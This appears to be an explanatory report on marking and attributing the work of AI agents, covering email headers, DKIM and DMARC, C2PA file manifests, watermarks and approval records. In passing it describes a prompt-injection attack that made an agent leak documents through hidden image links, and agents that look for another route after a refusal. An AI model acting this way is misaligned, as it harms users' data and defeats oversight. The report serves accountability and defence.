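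Even if both checks succeed, the tag is "simply a claim by the sender", as Chuang and Gustafsson put it. The signature doesn't show how Alice's mail server determined that an agent was at work. The tag is self-declared if the agent's program writes the field and the server signs whatever it receives, and platform-set if the server recognises the agent from its sign-in and writes the field itself. Bob's server can't distinguish the two cases. A company could make its tags more reliable by having its mail server delete any "Agent-of" field in an outgoing message and write its own, but the draft doesn't require this.

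The draft is the individual work of its two authors. It is labelled experimental and is on a publication route outside the IETF's consensus process. The first version is dated 19 June 2026 and expires on 21 December unless the authors renew it. No second version seems to have appeared. The draft mentions no mail service that writes or reads the fields. Anyone could still use the fields after the draft expires, but developers would have less reason to expect others to do so.

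### One message and three signatures

Suppose Alice's agent sends the email about the delivery date, with alice@example.com in the "Agent-of" field and a valid signature that covers the field, and that example.com publishes a DMARC record. The result of the second check then depends on the signing domain.

| Signing domain | Relaxed alignment with alice@example.com | What Bob's server may use |
|---|---|---|
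| example.com | Pass, since the domains are identical | The mark and Alice's address |
| agents.example.com | Pass, since both belong to example.com | The mark and Alice's address |
| agentcompany.example | Fail, since the organisational domains differ | At most the mark that an agent sent it |

To check the second case, Bob's server looks for DMARC records at agents.example.com, then example.com, then "com". Usually, the shortest name with a record is the organisational domain, which here is example.com. The server does the same for Alice's address and also gets example.com.

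In the third case, the signature is valid, and agentcompany.example did vouch for the message. But any company could sign a message that names Alice as the responsible person, even if she has never heard of the company. Without the alignment check, a spammer could send a million emails and direct the complaints to her. The draft appears to let Bob's server keep the mark that an agent sent the message, because that part requires only a valid signature, but the server must not rely on Alice's address.

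Changing the "From" address doesn't fix this. If the agent company puts its own address there, the message passes DMARC, but "Agent-of" still fails because Alice's domain differs from the company's. If the company uses Alice's address, its signature fails DMARC's alignment check as well.

#### Letting an outside company sign

Alice's employer can solve the problem by sending the agent's mail through its own server, which signs for example.com. This already happens when an agent works through the employer's Gmail or Outlook account, if the administrator has set up signing for the domain. Alternatively, the employer can publish the agent company's public key in its own DNS records, as firms often do for newsletter services, so that the agent company can sign as example.com.

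Under that second solution, the agent company can use the same key to sign mail in the name of anyone at example.com. Restricting the company to a subdomain may not prevent this. Herr and Levine describe an attacker who controls evil.example.com and sends mail from foo@example.com, which passes DMARC under relaxed alignment. They suggest strict alignment, but Chuang and Gustafsson specify relaxed alignment for their tag. An agent company that runs a subdomain could therefore name any employee as responsible, including people who have never used its agents.

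Large public mail services have a similar problem. All Gmail users share the domain gmail.com, and alignment compares only domains, so a gmail.com signature alone can't show that the person in "Agent-of" matches the account that sent the message. Gmail would have to check this before signing. The check should be easy because Gmail can identify the sending account, but Bob's server has to trust that Gmail made it.

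### What forwarding does to a tag

Many messages pass through another server on the way to the recipient. For example, a university may forward its graduates' mail. Forwarding usually makes the SPF check fail because the forwarding server's network address is not on the original domain's list. The DKIM signature generally remains valid if the server doesn't change the message, so a tag covered by that signature can still be verified.

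Mailing lists often add the list's name to a message's subject or a footer to its text. Such changes can break the DKIM signature (Chuang, 2024, *Identifying Email Forwarding*). If Alice's agent posts to a list that adds a footer, the hash in the signature no longer matches the text. "Agent-of" is still in the header, unchanged, but the draft forbids Bob's server from using it on the basis of the broken signature.

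The list may add its own signature. If that signature covers "Agent-of", the tag has a valid signature that doesn't align with Alice's address, as with the outside agent company. Subscribers' servers may detect that an agent sent the message, but they have to rely on the list for that information.

#### Damage to ordinary mail

The same weakness disrupted human email when large consumer mail services began asking receivers to reject mail that failed DMARC. Suppose Alice posts to a mailing list by hand and her domain has a reject policy. The list's footer breaks her signature. The SPF check passes, but for the list's domain, which doesn't align with hers, so Bob's server rejects the message. The list's software treats the rejection as a sign that Bob's address no longer works, and may cancel his subscription.

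Lists have responded by rewriting "From". Alice's address may become something like alice=example.com@user.somelist.example, which belongs to the list's domain and aligns with the list's signature. Herr and Levine call such workarounds "far from ideal", but list operators have come to accept them. The current standard forbids receivers to reject a message solely because of the sender's reject policy, and it advises domains whose users post to lists not to publish such a policy. Herr and Levine don't expect this advice to have much effect, since few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail.

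ARC, an earlier attempt at a technical solution, had forwarding servers record the results of the checks they made when a message arrived. The next server could take those results into account if it trusted the forwarder. ARC never became widely used. In April 2026 the IETF assigned its DMARC working group to reclassify it as historic, according to *DKIM2 (draft-ietf-dkim-dkim2-spec-01)* (Azad, 2026).

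#### What DKIM2 would change

A proposed successor to DKIM would let the receiving server undo a mailing list's changes to a message. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) requires every server that alters a message to attach a "recipe" for restoring the previous version. The recipe specifies which parts of the current message to copy and what original text to put back. Each server that passes the message on also adds a new signature and keeps the old ones.

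When Alice's agent posts to a list that uses DKIM2, example.com signs the original message. The list adds its footer, a recipe for removing it, hashes of the new version, and a second signature. Bob's server verifies the list's signature and follows the recipe to recover the original, which it checks against example.com's hashes and signature. If the original matches, the server again has a valid signature from Alice's domain, and "Agent-of" should pass the alignment check. Chuang and Gustafsson already ask receivers to use DKIM2 results where they are available.

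A recipe can also restore header fields, so a receiver could recover a tag that a mailing list had removed, as long as the list recorded the removal. However, DKIM2 leaves certain header fields unsigned, so a tag would get this protection only if its field were signed.

DKIM2 also deals with replay, in which someone obtains one signed message and sends it on to thousands of people. The original DKIM signature stays valid on every copy, and the tag would too. An attacker could get Alice's agent to write one email that suits them and then send it out in bulk, and every copy would name Alice as the responsible person. In DKIM2, each signature includes the addresses that the sending server used for that step, so an unexpected new recipient can be detected.

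A domain owner can partly address the subdomain problem by publishing a flag that controls whether subdomains may vouch for "From" addresses at the parent domain. "Agent-of" would need a similar rule to get the same protection.

DKIM2 is still an IETF working-group draft, and Clayton and colleagues published its ninth revision on 1 November 2026. Three implementations had worked together successfully by July, according to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2* (2025, updated that month). Mail servers will have to support both versions of DKIM for a long time, and *DKIM2 BCP* (Herr, 2026) recommends that senders and forwarders sign with both. A mailing list that adds a footer without a recipe will still break signatures, so tagged mail will benefit only as lists upgrade.

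### How authentication spread

DMARC has existed since 2012, but most domains did not use it for more than a decade. EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, examined 1.8 million leading email domains and found valid DMARC records at about 27 per cent of them in 2023 and about 48 per cent in 2025.

In between, the largest receivers had changed their rules. From February 2024 Google required anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Yahoo introduced similar rules for bulk senders. Microsoft followed in May 2025 for high-volume mail to its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. Google later reported a 65 per cent fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. Other factors, such as growing concern about phishing, may have contributed to the rise in DMARC records, but a sender who risks losing access to Gmail has an unusually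 strong reason to publish one.

Many senders did only what the rules required. Google accepted a DMARC policy of taking no action on mail that failed the check, and in 2025 only about 8 per cent of the domains in EasyDMARC's sample had a policy of rejecting such mail. If receivers required an agent tag, some companies would probably also do the minimum, for instance by filling "Agent-of" with a shared address that nobody reads.

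Authentication also had a limited effect on unwanted mail, because spammers can buy domains and authenticate their mail too. Herr and Levine state that a DMARC pass implies no judgement about the message or the domain's owner. If a hijacked agent emailed private files to an attacker, the signature, the DMARC result and the tag could all be correct. The checks would still help Bob's server decide whose reputation to adjust afterwards.

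Agent tags would be much harder to make compulsory than signatures. A receiver can immediately tell that a message has no valid DKIM signature and refuse it. But most mail from people would rightly have no "Agent-of" field, so a missing field doesn't show that a sender broke a rule. *Hardware Email Attestation* (Drake, 2026) proposes proof that a particular physical device sent the message. This would tie the sender to a piece of hardware without showing who wrote or sent the text.

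Authentication helps honest senders reach the inbox, whereas a tag may lead recipients or their software to give a message lower priority. A sales company whose agents write convincing personal emails therefore has little reason to tag them unless a law or a mail provider requires it.

Providers can more easily tag mail from agents they already recognise. When a declared agent sends mail through Google's new Gmail server, for example, Google could write the account's address in "Agent-of" itself before Gmail signs the message. The agent's developer would have nothing more to do, and receivers would not have to impose a rule on senders.

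## Tagging files and documents with content provenance standards

When a recipient saves an attachment, the email's "Agent-of" field stays in the mailbox, and a file shared through a link may never have had an email header. A file's tag therefore has to be in the file or in the records of the service that stores it. The best-known standard for putting it in the file comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and several camera makers. The standard specifies signed records, called Content Credentials, of how a photo, video or document was made and what has happened to it since. C2PA created them mainly to combat misleading media, so they describe content in detail but contain little about sending or sharing.

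### What a C2PA record contains

A record is technically called a manifest. The program that creates or changes a file writes the manifest, which consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a statement about the file, such as which software edited it. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how version 2.4 of the specification applies to AI.

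The list of actions is the most useful assertion for tagging an agent's work. Version 2.2 of C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, defines more than two dozen actions, including "created", "opened", "edited", "converted" and "published". A program lists "created" first if it makes a new file, or "opened" first, followed by its changes, if it changes an existing one. Each action can include a time and the software that performed it. The field for the software is named "softwareAgent", but it also covers ordinary programs, such as photo editors, and even hardware.

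An action can also have a digital source type, which classifies the content. C2PA takes most of the values from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that an AI model produced the content entirely. "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that somebody used an AI model to add to, correct or enhance it, and "humanEdits" identifies a person's work. If an agent has just drafted a report, the action might look like this, with the source type shortened:

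```
{
  "action": "c2pa.created",
  "when": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Agent", "version": "2.0" },
  "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
}
```

A separate, optional assertion can name the AI model and give the level of human oversight, for which C2PA's example value is "prompt_guided".

The program ties the manifest to the file by storing a hash of the file's contents in another assertion. A Word document is a ZIP archive of many small files. The program hashes each of them except the manifest, and also hashes the archive's table of contents so nobody can add a file unnoticed.

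The program then lists each assertion and its hash in the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a proposed addition to the standard, notes that this signature comes from the vendor of the software or hardware. If Alice edits a report, the signature on the record is from her word processor's vendor, not from Alice.

Anyone can create a key, so a program that checks manifests also examines the signer's certificate. C2PA maintains a trust list of authorities that issue certificates for this purpose. Under version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), a manifest is "valid" if it is well formed, its signature is correct, and the certificate was in date and not revoked. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an authority that the checking program accepts. Users can add their own authorities. A company could therefore sign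 its agents' files and have its employees' software trust the signature, while a customer's software might rate the same files as valid but not trusted.

"Trusted" describes the signer's identity and doesn't mean the assertions are true. A signer can pass on an assertion without vouching for it, because the claim lists the assertions the signer created separately from those it gathered elsewhere. If an outside agent told a word processor that it had drafted a report, the word processor could list that statement as gathered. Readers could then tell a self-declared tag from one set by the platform, which they can't do with "Agent-of".

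### One report in three programs

Suppose Alice's agent drafts a quarterly report as a Word file, Alice rewrites the summary, and a separate program converts the result to PDF. If all three programs support C2PA, the agent's software writes the first manifest, with the "created" action above. It can also store the prompt as one of the inputs, but C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal or sensitive data. A stored prompt such as "don't mention the Leeds redundancies" would go to everyone who received the report.

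When Alice saves her changes, her word processor writes a second manifest. It lists "opened", with a reference to the first manifest, and then "edited", with the source type "humanEdits". It includes a new hash and a new signature. The file keeps both manifests. The latest one is the active manifest, and its hash must match the file. The word processor can also record which paragraphs Alice changed.

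"humanEdits" is an inference by the word processor. If Alice pasted in two paragraphs from a chatbot, or an agent typed them by controlling her screen, the word processor might well record them as hers. Like a webmail page, it has difficulty telling real keystrokes from synthetic ones.

The converter then adds a third manifest, listing "opened" and "converted". A reader can check the PDF against the hash in this manifest and can still verify the signatures on the first two manifests. But the reader can't check the hashes in those two, because they describe Word files the reader doesn't have. The converter should have checked the second manifest before using the file, and the third manifest includes the results of that check.

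| Step | If the program supports C2PA | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts the report | The manifest names the agent's software and marks the text as AI-generated | The file has no record |
| Alice edits it | A second manifest records human edits and refers to the first | The first manifest disappears, or stays with a hash that no longer matches |
| The converter exports it | A third manifest records the conversion and refers to the second | The PDF has no record |

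A gap in the middle of a file's history can be misleading. If Alice's word processor drops the first manifest but the converter supports C2PA, the converter opens a Word file with no history, records its origin as unknown, and signs the PDF. The PDF then has a trusted manifest that doesn't mention the agent. C2PA allows readers to assume that other actions took place unless a program explicitly states that its list of actions is complete.

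### Who made the file and who shared it

A file-sharing service needs a record of who uploaded a file, opened access to it or sent it, and even a complete manifest leaves out most of this. The closest standard action is "published", which means somebody released the file to a wider audience. A program can add this action in an update manifest, which is for cases where the content hasn't changed. But "published" doesn't distinguish between inviting one colleague and creating a link that anyone can open.

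The list of actions also has no field for the person responsible. Earlier versions had an "actors" field, which C2PA removed in version 2.0. *Identity Assertion* would partly fill this gap by letting a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and document their role in making the file. Alice could then appear as the report's editor, but the manifest still wouldn't show who had given whom access.

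In PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork, the agent leaked recent documents through links that needed no login. If employees had written those documents themselves, accurate manifests would have described them as human work, and a rule that blocked AI-generated files from leaving the company would not have stopped the leak. The same rule would block a report that Alice's agent drafted, even if Alice read it and shared it herself.

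Sharing usually doesn't change the file at all. When someone creates a link, the service updates its own list of who may open the file. The service could add an update manifest each time, but copies that people had already downloaded would lack it. If the manifest named the recipients, every later recipient could read the names of the earlier ones. This information therefore belongs in the service's sharing record. The two records could divide the work like this:

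| Question | Manifest in the file | Sharing record at the service |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Creation, edits and conversions | Uploads, links, invitations and changes of permission |
| What software acted? | The program that wrote or edited the content | The agent that shared the file, and its session |
| For whom? | A named person, if somebody adds an identity assertion | The account and the responsible person |
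| Who can open the file? | Not recorded | Named people or anyone with the link, and until when |
| Which version? | A hash of the content | The manifest's identifier or the same hash |

The last row lets an investigator match a sharing event to the exact version of the file. The service can fill in most of its column when it recognises the agent from the agent's sign-in, for example through an "act" claim. A recipient at another company can't read that column, so the service would also have to tag the notification email or the page where the recipient opens the file.

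### Word files, PDFs and plain text

The C2PA standard specifies how to embed a manifest in PDF files, in Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint formats, and in OpenDocument, the format LibreOffice uses. In a Word file, Word's own digital signature must be added before the C2PA manifest, because adding it later would change the archive that the manifest's hashes cover. In a PDF, the document signature comes last and covers the manifest too.

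Developers can already write these records with the programming library *c2pa-zip 0.2.0*, which embeds manifests in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OpenDocument files. An agent's developer could use it to mark every document the agent produces, without support from any office suite. It is unclear which of the major suites themselves write a manifest when a user saves a text document. Support for images is further along. Microsoft attaches Content Credentials to pictures from some of its AI image generators, so a report may include an image with a full record next to text with none.

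Plain text is harder to tag because a .txt file has nowhere to put metadata. One solution is to keep the manifest in a second file or in a C2PA manifest repository, a database that a checking program can search. A second file is easy to lose, since people who forward the text may not know it exists.

Version 2.3, published in January 2026, added a way to put the manifest in the text itself. This method uses variation selectors, invisible Unicode characters that normally choose between two forms of the preceding character, such as a coloured and a black-and-white emoji. There are 256 of them, so each can represent one byte of the manifest. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a programming library, also supports two methods for structured text. One puts the manifest in a comment, as in program code, and the other uses HTML tags.

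The invisible characters remain when someone copies and pastes the text, but they take up a lot of space. A manifest of 3,000 bytes becomes 3,000 invisible characters, or about 12,000 bytes in the most common text encoding, which is excessive for a two-line chat message. If a recipient copies only one paragraph, the hash no longer matches. Attackers also use invisible characters to hide prompt injections, so a filter that removes them to protect an agent would also remove the manifest. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, brought the scheme to the Unicode Consortium's technical committee for discussion but did not propose a particular response.

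### How often platforms use the records

Most of the practical evidence comes from social media. Indicator, a publication about online deception, made 516 posts over three weeks for an audit that appeared in October 2025. The audit found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content, although technology companies had been promising such labels for two years.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and again found the results "inconsistent and often underwhelming". LinkedIn and Pinterest did best but also fell short.

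Some of the failures came from where the label was stored. Instagram recognised certain images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI writes the digital source type into the image's ordinary metadata, whereas OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA manifest. All three companies take the value from the same vocabulary, but the IPTC concluded that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't read the field that Meta uses.

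The audits counted visible labels, which is a stricter test than whether the data survived. A platform that shows no label may have deleted the manifest, failed to read it, or read it but chosen not to display a label. A Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database calls Content Credentials "effectively useless" if social media platforms don't implement them. That is too pessimistic for a company's own documents, because the company chooses both the program that writes the manifest and the one that reads it.

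Results for videos on TikTok also don't apply directly to reports in SharePoint. Social media sites usually compress uploads, which changes the file and often removes its metadata. A file-storage service has less reason to compress files, but it may still make small changes. SharePoint, for instance, can add its own document properties to an Office file during upload. The manifest may survive this, but the hash in it will no longer match the file, and a checking program can't determine from the mismatch alone whether SharePoint or a forger changed the file.

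### Watermarks as a backup

An invisible watermark puts information into the content itself, for instance by slightly changing an image's pixels. If a website deletes the manifest, a program can read an identifier from the watermark and use it to find a copy in a repository. A fingerprint serves a similar purpose without altering the content, because a program calculates it from features of the image and searches for a close match. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, describes both as additional layers for recovering lost credentials.

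This recovery works only if somebody stored the manifest in a repository that the program can search. The original hash normally won't match the altered file, so the reader has to rely on the watermark or fingerprint to link the file to its manifest.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark has to affect the choice of words. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, with a different division at each position. The model slightly favours words from one half, and a detector with the key counts how many of them appear. In ordinary text of *n* words, about half should come from the favoured half by chance. If the detector counts *k*, it calculates

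*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2),

which is the number of standard deviations above chance. If a watermark raises the share of favoured words to 60 per cent, the typical results are:

| Text | Favoured words | *z* | Unmarked texts that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message of 25 words | 15 | 1 | About 1 in 5 |
| Report of 400 words | 240 | 4 | Fewer than 1 in 20,000 |
| The same report after a person replaces half the words | 220 | 2 | About 1 in 40 |

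The detector can identify the untouched report with confidence, but the chat message is too short for that. Alice's edits make the report ambiguous because the words she chooses match the key only by chance. At a threshold of 2, a company that checked 10,000 documents written by people would wrongly flag about 250 of them. Office text can be even harder to mark than this calculation suggests, because the model has few alternative wordings for names, prices and standard contract clauses.

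A text watermark typically shows only that a certain model produced the words, not which person was responsible. It can't show that an agent shared a file that a person wrote.

Detectors have their own problems. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies, and fooled all but one.

### Meta's "Made with AI" labels

A platform can read provenance data successfully and still give people the wrong impression. In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts across its platforms "Made with AI". It relied on "industry standard" signals to detect the use of generative AI, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*.

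Photographers soon found Instagram's "Made with AI" label on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, got it on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken on film 40 years earlier. APH Networks' *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’* reports that he guessed the cause was Adobe's cropping tool and the way he had flattened the image. Meta explains that an editing tool that uses AI to change a photo's size or colour may leave a signal in the file, which Meta's systems read when deciding whether to add a label.

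Meta acknowledged in *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, published by Partnership on AI, that even minor AI edits had triggered the label. In July 2024 it changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* pointed out that this didn't satisfy everyone, because people who clicked still saw the words "made with AI". Meta's help page now distinguishes content created with AI from content only modified with it.

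The signals in these photos may well have been accurate, since an AI tool had changed them. Meta's mistake was to give retouched photographs the same label as entirely artificial ones. The digital source types already distinguished the two, but even those types are broad. For example, "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" could describe a photo from which AI removed a speck of dust or one in which it replaced the whole background.

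Documents would have the same problem if a file-sharing service reduced the manifest to a single label. The service could label Alice's report "Made with AI" whether an agent had corrected its spelling or written half of it. C2PA's option to mark individual paragraphs would help if the service displayed those marks. A tag on the act of sharing mostly avoids this problem, because either an agent or a person created the link, regardless of how much the agent edited the file.

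## When a person and an agent share the work

It is easy to tag a sharing link if an agent created it alone or a person created it by hand. In much office work, though, the two share the task. Suppose Alice's assistant can write and send email for her, and five things happen over the year:

- The assistant drafts a reply to a customer. Alice reads it and clicks "Send".
- Alice writes a notice about new prices. The assistant works out which forty customers need it and sends it to them.
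- The assistant drafts a message and shows Alice an approval box. She clicks "Approve" without reading, and the assistant sends the message.
- In March, Alice tells the assistant to email a client a progress report every Friday. It is still doing so in November.
- Alice asks for a meeting with Bob. The assistant starts a scheduling agent, which writes to him.

Software could tag whatever an agent sent, or whatever an AI model wrote. It could also record each step and who took it, instead of using a yes-or-no tag.

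| Case | Tag by who pressed "Send" | Tag by who wrote the content | Record each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts, person sends | No tag | Tag | The assistant drafted, Alice sent |
| Person writes, agent sends | Tag | No tag | Alice wrote, the assistant chose the recipients and sent |
| Person approves without reading | Tag, unless approving counts as pressing "Send" | Tag | The assistant drafted, Alice approved after one second, the assistant sent |
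| Scheduled task | Tag | Tag | Alice set up the task in March, the assistant wrote and sent in November |
| One agent starts another | Tag | Tag | Alice asked, the assistant started the scheduling agent, which wrote and sent |

The yes-or-no rules disagree about the customer reply and the price notice. They agree about the Friday reports and the message to Bob, but the tag doesn't show whether anyone has looked at the reports in eight months or whether Alice knows that the scheduling agent exists.

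### Tagging by who pressed "Send"

This rule is the easiest to apply, because a mail server that recognises an agent's sign-in can already identify the agent's requests. It would have tagged the Teams message in the Copilot Cowork attack. It leaves Alice's reply to the customer untagged, which is defensible because she had a chance to notice anything odd in the draft.

Under this rule, an agent's work counts as a person's if a person clicks "Send". A sales company could have its agents write 500 emails and pay somebody to click "Send" on each. At two seconds per email, this would take about 17 minutes, and all 500 would go out without a tag. The rule is also ambiguous when the agent's message goes out only after a person clicks an approval box. If Alice clicked it, her employer could argue that she sent the message, because it would not have gone out otherwise.

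The rule can also wrongly suggest that an agent wrote a person's words. Alice wrote every word of the price notice, but customers who see a tag may think a machine wrote it. A security filter should still treat the notice as an agent's message, because the assistant chose the recipients and could have included the wrong ones.

### Tagging by who wrote the content

Recipients who want to know whether a person wrote to them may prefer this rule, but it needs a threshold. Alice's mail program might correct her spelling, finish her sentences and soften her tone. If any contribution from an AI model counts, nearly every message will have a tag once such aids are common, and the tag will no longer help anyone pick out the messages that need care. (The EU's AI Act exempts standard assistive editing from its own marking duty.)

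In March 2026 Microsoft added a setting to VS Code, its code editor, that credits Copilot as a co-author when AI has written some of the code. The setting was off by default. It's FOSS reports that a product manager changed the default to "all", the broadest option, in April, and that Microsoft didn't mention the change in a release note. Copilot's name then appeared even on work done without it, according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119 after developers complained.

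Some projects use a scale instead of a threshold. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of open-source projects' rules for contributors, quotes the scale used by the picoclaw project. Contributors must state whether AI wrote the code and they only checked it, AI wrote a draft that they changed significantly, or they led the work themselves. A person can answer this fairly easily, but software would have to guess from the amount of text that changed. If an agent drafts a sales quote and Alice corrects only the price, almost all the words are still the model's, but she decided the most important part.

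### Recording each step

A step record can show that the assistant drafted the quotation and Alice changed the price, so it doesn't need a threshold. C2PA's action lists already do something similar for files.

It also works best with agents that start other agents. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes "attribution-preserving trace trees" to prevent what he calls attribution dilution, roughly the loss of a clear link between an action and whoever was behind it as work passes between agents. Each step in such a tree points back to the step that caused it. An investigator could follow the links from the email to Bob through the scheduling agent and the assistant to Alice's request. The "Agent-of" field in an email would give only Alice's address.

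Keeping these records takes storage. In a preview feature for some of its business customers, GitHub streams a record of every request to Copilot and every response, including the content, up to 1 MB per record. If an agent calls the model 50 times during a task, it produces 100 records, or at most 100 MB. A thousand employees who each assign ten such tasks a day would produce up to a terabyte daily. Most records will be far smaller than the limit, but agents commonly resend the whole conversation with each call, so the same text may be stored many times.

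The content of the records is probably a bigger problem than their size. They would include Alice's instructions, such as "make this sound less annoyed", and the drafts she rejected. Timestamps would show that she approved a message after one second or worked until midnight. An employer could easily monitor staff with a log meant for investigating leaks. It would be safer to restrict access to the full record and send recipients only a short summary, such as "An agent wrote and sent this message, and Alice approved it."

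Deleting old records protects employees, but it can also erase the instruction behind a scheduled task. GitHub's customers can look up agents' activity for the past 180 days. If Alice's employer had the same limit, her instruction from March would be gone by November, and the log would contain only the assistant's Friday runs. The software should therefore copy who set up the task, and when, into the record of each run. It could also add the date a person last opened one of the reports.

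### When approval counts as the person's own act

A director who signs a letter her secretary wrote makes it her own, even if she barely glanced at it. Treating Alice's approval the same way works well enough for responsibility, since she answers for the message in any case. But if her approval removes the agent's tag, recipients will assume that a person considered the message. The reliability of that assumption depends on how carefully people review what they approve.

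Most of the evidence comes from programmers and is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's coding agent, which by default used to ask permission before many actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) caught it. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

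Anthropic was arguing for replacing Claude Code's permission prompts with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of the prompts, but most of those are probably harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, which is more informative because it shows that they don't click "yes" to everything.

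Developers who carefully review an agent's code seem almost as likely as others to approve its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Of all respondents, 36 per cent often gave this kind of approval for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, the category closest to sending email. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70 against 43 per cent). Perhaps they use agents more, although the gap remained when Wu and colleagues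 adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

The prompts are partly to blame. Most prompts in commercial coding agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and some products just ask "Allow this action?" *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. Of the 290 reports that paper examined, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

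An email preview is much easier to judge than a command, so office workers may do better than these programmers. But a preview may not show everything that matters. In the Cowork attack, the stolen links were in image addresses, which readers normally don't see.

Even people who check an agent's work may check the wrong thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

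It seems reasonable to count an approval as Alice's own act if the approval box showed her the complete message with its recipients and attachments, she could edit it, and her click covered only that version. Clicking "always allow" should not count as approval of later messages, and software should not infer from a long run of approvals that she trusts the agent. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. They also dealt with agents that looked for another route after a refusal, so a step record should include refusals. If Alice forbids the assistant to attach a file and it sends a link to the file instead, an investigator would want to see both events.

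When a user approves a message that an agent drafted, no software can confirm that she read it, so her approval should add her name to the record and leave the agent's tag in place. A careful reviewer then gets the same tag as a careless one. Recording the reviewer's edits would partly solve this, but a person who reads a good draft closely may have nothing to change.

### How coding platforms record responsibility

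Programmers have the most developed practice for shared work. They save each set of changes as a commit, which names an author, and then open a pull request to propose adding their commits to the project. Someone usually reviews and approves the request before merging it. Coding agents now take part in all these steps.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, August 2026, revised September) compares what coding platforms record with what the providers' terms require of users. Farrag and Saber archived 121 items, including the documentation for four agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers. For nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the finished code, they noted who may act, whom the record names, who has to check the work, who bears the consequences, and what evidence remains.

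A second person independently repeated part of the classification and agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. The study's claims that something is undocumented are less reliable, since other readers refuted five of the original eight. The study also covers only what companies publish, which may differ from what their software does.

GitHub's audit log has the clearest marks for agents. Its fields include "actor_is_agent", "agent_session_id" and "user", which identifies the person who initiated the action. These fields would settle several of Alice's cases, but Farrag and Saber found "agent_session_id" in the field list of only one event, the creation of a pull request. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* also lists "actor_is_bot" for many events, even a change of billing plan, without defining it. An administrator can therefore distinguish an agent from a person but can't tell what GitHub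 counts as a bot.

The log is weaker on approvals. Its fields for a submitted review don't show whether the reviewer approved the changes or only commented, or what the reviewer checked. The reviewer may also be an agent. Cursor offers a feature in which an agent approves pull requests below a risk level the customer chooses, and GitHub announced a similar option for Copilot on 1 September. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, but Farrag and Saber found no record anywhere that shows whether a user did so.

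Unlike office software, GitHub doesn't let the person who asks Copilot's cloud agent for a pull request approve it, so a project that requires approvals needs another person to review it. Under that rule, Alice's click in the approval box would not count as an independent review, because she requested the message. Requiring a colleague's approval for every email would be absurd, but a company might want it for a message to its whole customer list.

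Scheduled work is no easier to attribute in programming than in email. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation. Cursor runs an automation under its creator's login until someone makes it a team automation, and then runs it under a shared account. The record may therefore name a person who has forgotten about the task, or a shared account that doesn't identify anyone.

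### What co-author lines leave out

The most visible mark of shared work is a line at the end of a commit's description:

```
Fix rounding in invoice totals

Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
```

Programmers used co-author lines to credit each other long before agents existed. A line naming an agent shows that it contributed something, but not which parts it wrote, whether anybody read them, or whether it started other agents.

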